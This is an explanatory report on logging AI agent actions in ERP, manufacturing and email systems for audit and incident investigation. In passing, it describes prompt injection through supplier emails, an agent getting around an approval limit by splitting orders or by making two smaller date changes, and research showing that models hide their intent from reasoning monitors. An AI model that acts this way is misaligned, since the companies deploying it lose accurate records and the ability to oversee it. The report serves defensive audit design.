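# Logging and retention of AI agent actions in ERP, manufacturing and email systems

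## What agent logs are and why companies need them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over several steps. Companies connect agents to their enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which holds orders, stock, invoices and accounts; to their manufacturing execution system (MES), which directs and records production on the shop floor; and to their mailboxes. The software that runs an agent keeps a log of what the agent did in these systems. This agent log covers the inputs, the agent's requests to other systems, any approvals by people, and the results.

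The use of AI agents already appears to be common. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* cites a Google Cloud survey of 3,466 senior business leaders in which more than half said they had deployed agents and 39% said they had more than ten in production. Google sells agent software, so these figures may well be too high.

### How an agent reaches company systems

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it supplies a list of tools, each with a name and a description. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to use one of these tools, for example to read a message or update an order. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then picks the next step.

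Many vendors now offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other systems. Microsoft runs an MCP server for Dynamics 365, its ERP product. The server's data tools create, read, update and delete records directly. Its form tools work through the same forms a clerk would use, so the agent opens a form, sets a field and saves. Its action tools run business logic that developers have coded. Changing one delivery date may take a single data call or half a dozen form calls, so "one action" is an ambiguous unit for counting log entries. An agent with the security role "Purchasing Agent" receives only the forms, fields and records that the role covers, and the server rejects calls to anything else.

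Mailboxes connect in much the same way. Dynamicspedia's *Enable Model Context Protocol (MCP) in the Dynamics 365 F&O sidecar* (2025), a practitioner's guide, describes tools for creating and sending emails that appear in the same menu as the database tools. An agent can also connect to an MES if the MES has a programming interface. The MCP gateway from SAP, an ERP software maker, accepts interfaces from other vendors' systems as well as SAP's own. The agent can then move a production order or write to a supplier through the same kind of operation, although each action takes effect in a different system with its own records.

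### One run of a purchasing agent

The following example is invented, and so are all its figures. A mid-sized manufacturer in the EU has a purchasing agent that handles suppliers' messages about late parts. The agent logs in with a service account, a login that belongs to software and not to a person. Company policy lets it move a delivery date by up to ten days; beyond that, a buyer must approve. One morning it does the following:

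1. An email arrives in the purchasing mailbox and triggers the agent. The agent's software assigns a run ID, a number that joins everything from this trigger to the end of the task.
2. The agent reads the email. The supplier writes that 200 pump housings due on 10 November will arrive on 17 November.
3. It finds the purchase order in the ERP system and changes the delivery date to 17 November.
4. It searches the MES for production orders that need the housings, finds one that starts on 12 November, and moves it to 18 November.
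5. It replies to the supplier, confirms the new date, and the run ends.

Each step produces several log entries, because the model's request, the tool call, the response and any retry each get their own entry. The example assumes 25 logged events per run and 400 runs a day, or 10,000 events a day.

### Three records of the same morning

This run also leaves traces outside the agent log. The ERP system, the MES and the email system each keep their own record of changes and access, called a native audit trail. The company's login and network systems keep a security log of who signed in, from where, and with what permissions.

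| Record | What it holds about the run | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent log | The email, each tool call and response, the reply | Proof that the ERP system and the MES stored the new dates |
| Native audit trail | The old and new dates, the account, the time | The email that caused the change |
| Security log | The service account's login, its origin and its permissions | What the agent changed, and why |

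An auditor who has only the ERP trail can see that the service account moved a delivery date from 10 to 17 November, but can't link that change to the supplier's email or to the production order that moved a moment later. The agent log, however, may not show whether a change took effect. If the connection drops just after the agent sends its request, the log records only the request and a timeout, and the auditor needs the ERP trail to find out whether the date changed. A buyer can also set the date back an hour later without the agent's software recording it.

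The security log becomes useful when someone steals the service account's password. The thief can then change orders directly, without going through the agent. The ERP trail records these changes under the agent's account, but the agent log has no entries for those minutes, and the security log shows a login from an unfamiliar machine. An investigator finds the theft by comparing the three records and noticing that they disagree.

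However, the records can agree even when an action was illegitimate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, contains a scenario close to this example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and alters contracts and approves payments. Every action carries the trusted agent's identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation detects the attack late. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against system logs. These checks would catch an agent reporting a change that never happened, but they would not by themselves catch a real change that somebody tricked the agent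 into making, so the text the agent read is also important evidence.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

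Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. Auditability alone doesn't ensure accountability, because a company can hold excellent evidence and never review it.

A system that logs a great deal can still fail to be auditable, as the ten-day rule shows. If the company keeps only the agent log, and that log contains the new delivery date but not the old one, nobody can work out whether the agent stayed within ten days. Nian and colleagues call the policy in such a case undecidable from the record, a separate verdict from "comply" and "violate". They also prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field the policy depends on, no number of further entries will make the policy decidable. In the example, the company also has the ERP trail, which holds both dates, so an auditor can check the rule.

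A monitoring dashboard that shows prompts and tool names may be all an engineer needs to find a slow or broken step. But an auditor may not be able to reach a defensible conclusion from it without the approvals, the identity of the caller and some protection against later edits.

### What companies use the record for

Someone has to supervise the agent while it works. If it suddenly moves forty orders in an hour, a supervisor needs to notice within minutes and stop it. El Comercio's *Las implicancias del incidente Hugging Face en la ciberseguridad y gobernanza* reports that Marielle Ehrmann, a chief security officer who spoke at the SAP Connect conference in 2026, argued for a dedicated and detailed audit record so that staff can review an agent's actions at any time and stop it if necessary.

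Financial and quality auditors come much later, usually with no particular suspicion. They pick a purchase order or a production order and ask who changed it, why and with what authority. They need complete histories for a sample of orders more than they need live alerts.

An incident investigation starts after harm has occurred. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it, and the next day the recipient reports that it disclosed information it should not have. The purchasing agent could also cause an incident if it acted on a forged email about a delay. The housings arrive on 10 November after all, but the production line is not expecting them until the 18th, and the supplier denies writing the email. The investigator then needs the original message and a list of every other run that the same sender triggered.

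Once it is clear what happened, people will argue about who is responsible. The forger is to blame, but the manufacturer will also want to know whether a buyer approved the change, whether the agent exceeded its permissions, and whether its developer had promised a check on senders. Pierre le Roux, who heads the consultancy MOYO, lists the general questions in ITWeb's *SAP says enterprise context is key to predictive AI operations*: who gave the agent permission to act, what it was allowed to access, where its authority ended, and who is accountable for the outcome. Answering them requires records of permissions and approvals, some dating from months before the run, because the agent's final email doesn't contain this information.

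### Why agents strain ordinary logging

Business software has kept logs for decades, but logs matter more with agents, largely because an agent chooses its own steps, while a conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote down. If a conventional nightly job changes a delivery date, an investigator can read the code and usually run it again on the same data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that apparently identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions, because the model's output involves chance and the surrounding context varies. Running the purchasing agent again on the same email may therefore produce a different sequence of actions, so the log of the original run is often the only evidence of what it did. Emmanuel Raptopoulos, a regional president at the software vendor SAP, acknowledged to ITWeb that agents could behave unpredictably even with rules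 and controls in place, though he argued that good governance makes this much less likely.

Agents also act on text that outsiders write. The agent's software passes a supplier's email to the same model that selects the next tool call, so the agent may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the email, even if a human buyer would recognize them as odd. This technique is known as prompt injection. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. If an attack led an agent to change an ERP record, the ERP trail would look routine because it would show a valid account making a permitted change.

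Agents also work too fast for one person to read everything they log. With 400 runs in an eight-hour day, a new one starts every 72 seconds on average. Reading the 10,000 daily events at ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours. The work is tedious because agent logs tend to be repetitive and loosely structured, with long stretches of context around a few entries that matter.

The last difficulty is that a log may name an employee for something an agent did. Some companies let an agent work with the login of the employee it assists, often because that is the quickest way to get it running. SAP warns against forwarding a user's login token to the target system in this way, because the agent gains all of that person's permissions and the system can no longer attribute actions properly. In the example, the ERP trail would show that a buyer moved the date, even though she was in a meeting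 at the time. SAP's remedy is to exchange the token for a narrower one that identifies both the agent and the person.

### Who has to provide the log

A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during execution and afterwards.

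In the companion report's division of responsibilities, agent developers build the logging, which should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the model's reasoning. They also provide a view in which users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers, the organisations that use the agent, adapt the logging to their operations, protect the logs, make them tamper-evident (so that later changes are detectable), and use the data for monitoring and alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the coordinating software has to keep their records coherent. These responsibilities are not legally binding, and the report describes its findings as exploratory.

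A manufacturer that buys its purchasing agent is a deployer, but it still depends on the developer for its logs. If the developer's software never records the ERP system's responses, the manufacturer has no record of them to protect. A manufacturer that builds the agent in-house has the duties of both developer and deployer. The contract may also shift responsibility. For example, SAP makes the customer or partner who deploys a third-party MCP server fully responsible for it, including its security and compliance.

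SAP plans to link its agent platform with OpenShell, an isolated environment for running agents, and to connect audit trails as part of that work. According to Digital Magazin's *Sechs Fragen an SAP vor dem Einsatz von OpenShell*, SAP has not said where those trails will be created or who will keep them. A buyer should get both answers in writing before the first agent goes live.

### The case against logging everything

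Logs cost money, and most of the effort goes into building, connecting and reading them. At 10,000 events a day, one agent at the example company generates 3.65 million a year. Logs also create privacy risks. This one would contain suppliers' correspondence, and its approval timestamps would show fairly exactly how quickly each buyer works. A thief who copied it would have much of the purchasing department's mail in one place. The log also would not have stopped the forged email from moving production to 18 November.

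Nian and colleagues reply that companies should design the evidence better, by recording selectively, redacting, encrypting, or storing summaries instead of full text. They also argue that one mechanism can both control an agent and record its actions. Their example is Aegis, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a protected record of the decision. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

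These results seem to weaken the objection about technical cost, with some reservations. Members of the same group built Aegis and tested it on a small, curated set of attacks. Somebody would also have to deal with the false alarms. If ten of the 25 events in each run were tool calls, a false alarm rate of 1.2% would flag about 48 harmless calls a day. On privacy, the researchers acknowledge that they have not established which protective methods preserve enough detail for an audit. The conflict between keeping records and deleting them also remains both a legal and a technical problem.

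A log prevents nothing if nobody reads it. Companies can also limit what the agent is able to do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that drafts replies for a buyer to check and send needs a much less detailed record than one that changes orders and writes to suppliers unsupervised. A company with no one to review the log would probably do better to start with the drafting agent.

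## What to record about each action

An agent that changes orders unsupervised needs a detailed record, but thousands of log entries a day can still omit the fact an auditor asks for. Nian and colleagues therefore start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and work back to the evidence it depends on.

### Five questions an auditor has to answer

In one scheme, a defensible verdict covers the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well the record is protected. Each part of the verdict requires a different property of the log. These properties are the scheme's five dimensions of auditability.

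| Dimension | Auditor's question | The question for the purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Which order did the agent change, and from which date to which? |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Had a check blocked an earlier attempt? |
| Policy checkability | Does the record settle whether the action complied? | Was the move within ten days, or did a buyer approve it? |
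| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | On whose authority did the agent act? |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Could someone have edited the entry since? |

Action recoverability can be split into two measures, coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the log contains for those actions. A buyer of logging software could easily confuse the two, and a vendor who promises to "log every action" is promising only coverage. Suppose a run contains eight relevant actions and an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each one. A log that records only the tool's name for all eight has 100% coverage and 20% fidelity. A log that describes four of them fully and omits the rest has 50% coverage and 100% fidelity.

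Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases of a run, such as retries, approvals and handovers to other agents. Nian and colleagues count the share of phases that the log shows and also how much is missing, because one missing phase in ten might be a single step or a thousand. They acknowledge that if the log shows no approval phase, an auditor can't tell whether there was no approval or the software failed to record it. Logging the start and end of each phase would help.

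The other properties depend on evidence integrity, since an auditor can't rely on even a detailed entry if an administrator could have rewritten it. Each of the others can also fail on its own, so good scores on four of the five properties don't make up for a bad score on the fifth. The scheme has thresholds for seven of its ten measures but includes no empirical guidance on setting them. It also lacks a formal proof that five dimensions are sufficient.

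### How one missing field can defeat a rule

Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents* states that a missing field leaves a policy undecidable exactly when the field is needed to check the policy and appears in none of the log entries that could bear on it.

To check the rule "orders above 10,000 euros need prior approval", an auditor needs to know the order's amount, whether it was approved, and when the approval and the order were made. If an agent places an order for 14,000 euros and the log records the supplier, items, amount, time and the ERP system's response, but has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the order broke the rule. The agent's other 3.65 million events that year don't help, because they lack the field too.

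The approval can have its own log entry, as long as an order number or run ID connects it to the order. The log also needs the time of the approval to show that it was prior to the order. Without that time, an auditor can't rule out that the buyer approved the order after the agent placed it.

Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", and the proof follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable policy. The result is also slightly too strict for a rule with a threshold. An order for 8,000 euros needs no approval, so an auditor can clear it from the amount alone. The rule is undecidable only for orders above the threshold, which are the ones it is meant to control.

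A record with every field filled in can still lead to a wrong verdict. An empty approval field could mean that nobody approved the order or that the software dropped the value, so it is better to record "not required", "requested", "granted" or "refused" each time. An agent could also split the purchase into two orders of 7,000 euros, each of which would pass. To catch this, a company has to write the rule to cover combined purchases and log what connects the orders, such as the purchase request they both serve.

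This suggests designing the log from the company's written rules. Someone lists the fields each rule needs, picks a few old orders and tries to decide each case from the record. The method works for rules that a program could check, but not for a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", where a person has to interpret the text. *Auditable Agents* leaves such rules as an open problem.

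It is unclear how often real agent software fails such tests. Nian and colleagues report 617 findings from an automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical, but these concern security weaknesses rather than logging. In 64% of them, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. The researchers argue that software with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but only indirect evidence about logging. Automated findings can also be wrong. When the researchers scanned another agent platform, OpenClaw, with a later version of the same tool, automated triage classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false alarms. Their literature survey, which bears more directly on the question, found no existing approach that covers all five dimensions and only two with any protection against unnoticed edits.

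### One complete log entry

In the purchasing agent's run, the most important entry is the one for the change to the purchase order. With invented values, it could look like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run ID | R-20261006-0147 | Joins all 25 events of the run |
| Step | 9 | Fixes the order of events and exposes gaps |
| Time (UTC) | 2026-10-06, 08:14:27.412 | Allows comparison with other systems |
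| Agent and model version | Purchasing agent 3.2; the vendor's exact model version | Identifies the software that chose the action |
| Configuration hash | 7f3a…c91e | Identifies the instructions, tools and limits in force |
| Trigger | Message ID of the supplier's email | Shows what started the run |
| Person represented | Head of purchasing, under mandate M-12 | Shows whose authority the agent used |
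| Permission used | Role "Purchasing Agent", right to change delivery dates | Shows what allowed the call |
| Tool | Update purchase order, version 1.4 | Shows how the agent made the change |
| Target record | Purchase order 4500017, line 20 | Identifies what the agent changed |
| Old and new value | 10 November 2026; 17 November 2026 | Allows a check of the ten-day rule, and a reversal |
| Policy decision | Allowed: 7 days, limit 10, rule D-4, version 2 | Shows which rule applied and the result |
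| Approver | Not required | Distinguishes "nobody needed" from "not recorded" |
| Target system's reply | Success, ERP change number 991203 | Shows the outcome and leads to the ERP trail |
| Pointer to stored content | Item C-55120 and its hash | Leads to the email and the full tool call |

The time is in UTC because local clocks go back an hour in autumn, and two events logged at 02:30 that night could be an hour apart. UTC doesn't correct a wrong clock, so the machines still have to synchronise their clocks.

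A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different fingerprint, so the configuration hash can show that somebody changed the agent's instructions between Monday and Tuesday. It doesn't show what changed, so the company also has to keep every version of the configuration, labeled with its hash. The entry also needs the dated or numbered model version, if the vendor supplies one, because vendors sometimes update a model without changing its name.

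The trigger and the person represented belong in separate fields. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) distinguishes who passed authority to whom from where the content came from. The supplier's email caused the run, but the supplier has no authority over the manufacturer's orders. That authority comes from the head of purchasing, who signed the mandate letting the agent move dates. A single "requested by" field would make it look as though the supplier had ordered the change. Separate fields also help an investigator identify prompt injection, in which outside text leads the agent to use authority that the text's sender never had.

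Developers are most likely to forget to log the old value, since the tool needs only the new date to make the change. The agent's software has to read that value from the order just before changing it, and store it. The software also has to log the ERP system's reply, because sending a request doesn't guarantee that the system stored the change. The ERP system's own change number is the quickest way to match the agent's record of the request with the ERP record of the change.

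The agent version, configuration hash, trigger and person represented rarely change within a run, so a company can store them once, in an opening entry under the run ID, instead of repeating them in all 25 entries. The company then has to keep that entry as long as the others, because the other 24 lose much of their value without it.

### Blocked attempts, retries and approvals

Most logs are at their best when everything works. Another supplier now writes that a part due on 10 November will arrive on the 24th, which is 14 days late and beyond the agent's limit. The main entries, in shortened form, would be:

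| Step | Time (UTC) | Event | Policy decision | Approver | ERP system's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 09:31:05 | Agent tries to move the date to 24 November | Blocked: 14 days, limit 10 | None | Not sent |
| 10 | 09:31:06 | Agent asks a buyer for approval | Pending | Requested from buyer 07 | Not sent |
| 11 | 09:52:40 | Buyer approves 24 November for this order | Approval A-318 granted | Buyer 07 | Not sent |
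| 12 | 09:52:41 | Agent sends the change, attempt 1 | Allowed under A-318 | Buyer 07 | Timeout, outcome unknown |
| 13 | 09:53:11 | Agent reads the order | Allowed | Not required | Date is still 10 November |
| 14 | 09:53:12 | Agent sends the change, attempt 2 | Allowed under A-318 | Buyer 07 | Success, 24 November stored |

A log of successful changes would contain only step 14. Nian and colleagues illustrate the risk with an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the sent email can't tell whether the agent tried to get around the policy.

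Worse, after the block at step 9, the purchasing agent could move the date to 17 November and then to the 24th. Each move is seven days, so the rule would allow both. The ERP trail would show two permitted changes, while the blocked attempt in the agent log would show that the agent first tried to move the date by 14 days. Perhaps the rule should count from the original date, but someone would have to notice the pattern before they could fix the rule.

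An approval entry should record the buyer's name, her approval and the exact change she saw, including the order and the date, because an approval for 24 November doesn't cover 28 November. It should also record the other information on her screen. If the agent showed her only a summary that left out the production order the delay would affect, that omission is relevant to who is responsible.

When an action is retried, the entry for each attempt should include an attempt number and a request ID that stays the same across attempts. An auditor can then see that two entries, such as steps 12 and 14, were attempts at the same change. This matters more for orders than for date changes, because setting the same date twice is harmless. Without the shared ID, a duplicate order looks like two separate decisions.

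### Whose action was it?

A system can record exactly which account made a request but little about who was responsible. For Surapani and colleagues, the central question is whose authority the agent is using, for what task and through which chain of delegation. The answer depends partly on how the agent logs in.

| How the agent logs in | What the ERP trail shows | What an auditor can't see there |
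| --- | --- | --- |
| With a buyer's own login | Buyer 07 changed the date | That an agent did it |
| With a shared service account | The purchasing service account changed the date | Which agent did it, and for whom |
| With its own identity, naming the person represented | Purchasing agent 01 changed the date for the head of purchasing | Which email led to the change |

The advantage of using a buyer's login is that the agent can never do more than she can. But the ERP trail attributes the agent's work to her, which causes particular trouble with approvals. If the agent changes an order under her login and she then approves it, the trail shows one person making and approving the same change, a pattern that financial auditors look for. A buyer who makes a bad change by hand can also blame the agent. The agent log can settle such disputes, but only if it is complete enough that a missing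 entry is evidence the agent did not make the change.

With a service account, the log doesn't name the wrong person, and the account keeps working when a buyer leaves the company. But it often has broad permissions, and several programs may share it. This can create a "confused deputy", a program with more authority than the person using it. A warehouse clerk who can't change purchase orders could ask the agent to do it, and the ERP system would accept the request because the service account has permission. The change would look normal if the log recorded only the account name, so the log also needs the clerk's identity and permissions at that moment.

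It is better to give each agent that changes records its own identity. The company can then withdraw one agent's access without stopping the others, and can compare each agent's behaviour with its own mandate. However, someone has to create these identities, review their permissions and close them when the agents are retired. An ERP trail may also record only one account name, so the person the agent acted for appears only in the agent log and the auditor needs both records.

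#### When one agent calls another

Delegation gets harder to record when agents hand work to each other. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a planning agent to reschedule production instead of doing it itself. The planning agent calls the MES under its own identity, so the MES trail shows "planning agent 02 moved production order 7781". That entry is correct, but it leaves out the purchasing agent, the head of purchasing and the supplier's email.

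Nian and colleagues describe a responsibility chain that runs from the immediate actor back to the person who gave the authority. Here it has four links: the MES tool, the planning agent, the purchasing agent and the head of purchasing. If the log shows only the first two, the recovered depth is two, and the action counts as unattributed because their completeness measure gives no credit for partial chains. This strictness is appropriate because the missing links are the ones an investigator most wants to find.

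To prevent the break, the purchasing agent has to pass on its run ID, the number of the step that made the request, the person it represents and the limits of its mandate, and the planning agent has to record these in its own entries. Surapani and colleagues note that in a well-formed system authority can only narrow as it moves along the chain. An auditor can test this by comparing the permission at each link. If the purchasing agent may move production by ten days and the planning agent moves it by thirty on its behalf, authority has grown somewhere along the chain.

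The planning agent also shouldn't accept what it receives without checking it. A compromised agent could falsely claim to represent the head of purchasing, and the log would record the false claim. A signed token that names the person, the agent and the permitted task offers some protection. However, Nian and colleagues point out that such tokens cover only the moment of authorisation and don't record later retries and handovers.

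Chains can also branch and merge. Two late deliveries might both lead the planning agent to move the same production order. A log with room for only one requesting run would have to drop one of them, so the field should accept several. Current tools still record too little. Aegis, the researchers' own program for checking tool calls, records the immediate actor and its session but not the full chain above it.

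Passing on a run ID is much easier than reconstructing a lost chain afterwards, which is only partly possible. Nian and colleagues describe a technique that hides statistical signals in each agent's text, so that an auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote what. With all agent identifiers removed, it attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of the text correctly, against at most 4.2% for other methods. The tests involved four to six agents, so random guessing would be right about 17% to 25% of the time, and the result is far too weak for assigning blame. The technique also has to influence how the model generates text, which a manufacturer using a vendor's hosted model probably can't arrange.

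### Full content, metadata, hashes or pointers

All the fields in the model entry except the last hold metadata. The metadata is enough to check the ten-day rule, but an investigator needs the text of the supplier's email to tell whether it was genuine or contained hidden instructions.

The simplest solution is to log every prompt, email and response in full, which gives an investigator the most information. But an engineer who opens the log to find a slow step can then read the suppliers' correspondence, and passwords may end up there if a tool receives them as parameters. Full logging also wastes space, because the agent's software usually sends the model the whole conversation so far with each new request. After ten requests, the log may hold ten copies of the same email.

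Storing only a hash of the email avoids nearly all of this. If the supplier later produces a message and claims that the agent read it, the company can hash that message and compare the result with the stored hash. But the company can't recover the email from the hash, so if both sides have deleted the message, it can prove that the agent read something but not what. Hashes of short, predictable texts are also easy to reverse by guessing. Someone who suspects that a field contained "approved" or "refused" can hash both words and see which matches.

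Logging a pointer to the content and a hash of it is usually the best compromise. The log holds the metadata, and a separate store with tighter access holds one copy of the content. The hash shows whether that copy has changed. The store can have its own deletion date, which helps with data minimisation, the legal principle that a company should process no more personal data than it needs. After the content is deleted, the log still records which order changed, when and on whose authority.

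The pointer has to lead to a preserved copy. If it leads to the message in the live purchasing mailbox, a buyer who deletes old emails can destroy evidence without knowing it. The software should remove passwords and access tokens before storing the copy, and note that it has done so.

Some actions need more detailed records than others. Reading a public price list hardly justifies storing a copy, but sending an email to a supplier does, because the exact wording may bind the company. When an agent changes a record, the log itself should include the old and new values, so that an auditor can still find them after the content store has deleted the rest.

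### The model's stated reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they choose an action. This reasoning is often useful to log, though it may not be the actual reason for the action. It might show that the agent compared two orders and picked the wrong one, or quote the sentence in the email that it acted on. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning caught far more cheating on coding tasks than one with access only to its actions.

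An agent's written reasoning may leave out what caused its action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These percentages may not carry over to purchasing, because both models are older and the test was multiple-choice. But an instruction planted in a supplier's email is similar to a hint planted in a question, and an investigator who reads only the reasoning could miss the instruction.

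Training can widen the gap between the reasoning an agent writes down and its actual reasons for acting. When Baker and colleagues put strong pressure on an agent during training to avoid suspicious reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning its intent. A company that uses a vendor's model generally can't tell how much of this training the model has had. Some vendors also return only a summary of the reasoning, so the company can't log the full text.

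Nian and colleagues, citing Zhao (2026), observe that an ordinary tool trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The software can record which content the model was given at each step, as a list of pointers, but the investigator has to infer which part of that content made the difference. To do this, she can rerun the step several times with and without the suspicious sentence and compare the results, provided the company has kept the configuration, the model version and the content. This comparison is better evidence than the model's own explanation, though a few runs won't prove much because results vary by chance.

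The reasoning of agents that change records or write to outsiders is therefore worth keeping, in the restricted content store and labelled "model's statement". It shouldn't fill the policy decision field or replace an approval. If the reasoning includes a sentence such as "the buyer has agreed to this", that is a reason to look for the approval entry.

### Two draft standards

Standards bodies are working on common rules for these logs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in all kinds of AI systems. The European counterpart is CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework*, whose first part, prEN 18229-1, covers logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one links it to the EU AI Act, whose Article 12 requires automatic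 logging in high-risk AI systems.

ISO/IEC 24970 groups the events that should trigger a log entry by source. Operational triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring triggers include drift in the model's behaviour and inputs from outside the intended domain. Human intervention is also a trigger. The headings don't include tool calls or handovers between agents, so a company with a purchasing agent would have to treat a changed order as the outcome of a request or define its own trigger.

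VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German electrical engineering association, lists what to log. For each error, this includes the code, message and severity, and how the error was handled (the failed operation, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery). The list also includes time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These records cover the timeout in the second example well. They are less useful for the first example, where nothing fails and the auditor mainly wants the old date and the authority behind the new one. VDE wrote its summary before the final draft, so some of these requirements may have changed.

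The draft standard has separate access provisions for users, providers and third parties. According to VDE, a company's governance rules determine who may read, write or delete logs, and outside recipients need permission and must guarantee that they will store the logs securely and later delete them. A manufacturer that sends its logs to the agent's developer for troubleshooting could include these conditions in the contract. The standard prescribes no fixed format, but an annex offers a sample data structure.

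Companies should also take seriously the warning in its introduction that developers and stakeholders can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that the answer can change later. The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

CEN's draft mainly addresses organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It ties the depth of the log to the harm that the system could cause. Its definition of an event is unusually useful for agents because it includes an expected change that does not occur. If the purchasing agent sends a new date and the ERP system never confirms it, the missing confirmation is an event, and the software should log it. Under the draft's definition of traceability for Article 12, an authority or the provider must be able to learn enough from the logs about how the system functioned to verify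 that it stayed within its intended purpose.

Neither standard appears to be in force yet. In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had reached public enquiry, which began on 28 May according to CEN's listing. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards institute DIN, uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still describes the European text as a final draft, so the title doesn't prove that the standard has been published. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists ISO/IEC 24970 as under development. The European catalogue gives planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European adoption of ISO/IEC 24970.

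The European date could come sooner. CEN-CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that certain AI drafts may skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with comments held over for the next version. If prEN 18229-1 is among them, the first published text may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. For now, a company can use both drafts as checklists, but it can't claim compliance with a finished standard.

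### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Engineers are more likely to come across OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to an agent's operations, such as calling a model, invoking an agent and executing a tool. Each operation becomes a "span", a timed record linked to the operation that started it. Standard fields cover the model requested, the model that responded, the agent's name and ID, the tool, the tool call's ID and the number of tokens (the units of text that vendors bill for).

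The ISO/IEC draft describes what a logging system should achieve but doesn't specify a format. OpenTelemetry specifies field names and leaves each company to decide whether the resulting logs would satisfy an auditor. The two work fairly well together, since a company could take its list of logging triggers from the draft and write the entries in OpenTelemetry's format, which many monitoring products can read.

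The conventions leave out prompts, responses and tool parameters by default. A company can choose to record them in the span, or use the pointer method to store them elsewhere and put a reference in the span. Links between spans can connect the purchasing agent's request to the planning agent's call if both agents pass the trace ID along. These links show which program called which, but not who had authority to ask for the change.

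In 2025 the conventions were still officially in development, so their field names could change between versions. They also had no standard fields for the approver, the policy decision, the person the agent was acting for or the previous value of a record. A company has to add these fields itself and should document the names it chooses, or two of its agents may record the same approval differently.

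Sampling is an easier mistake to make. Monitoring systems often keep only a fraction of traces, because an engineer looking for slow responses doesn't need all of them. If the company keeps one run in ten, the monitoring system has no record of 360 of the purchasing agent's 400 daily runs, and the forged email may well have arrived during one of those. The company should log every change, message, blocked attempt and approval through a separate path without sampling, under the same run ID as the monitoring data.

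## Logging in ERP and manufacturing execution systems

The ERP system and the MES have native audit trails, but how much these record depends on settings that an administrator may have chosen long before the company had any agents.

### What an SAP system records by itself

SAP's *How to Detect & Prevent*, a 2022 webinar on security logging, lists at least six kinds of log in S/4HANA, the company's current ERP product. Not all of them are on by default. An auditor of the purchasing agent will mostly use the change documents. Whenever someone changes a business object such as a purchase order, SAP writes a header (in table CDHDR) with the order number, a change number, the account, the time and the transaction that made the change. It also writes one line per changed field (in table CDPOS), with the old and new values. In the example, the header would contain order number 4500017, and a line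 would show the delivery date changing from 10 to 17 November. SAP writes change documents for purchase orders as standard, but only for fields that a developer has marked for logging. A company that has added its own fields to the order should check that they are marked.

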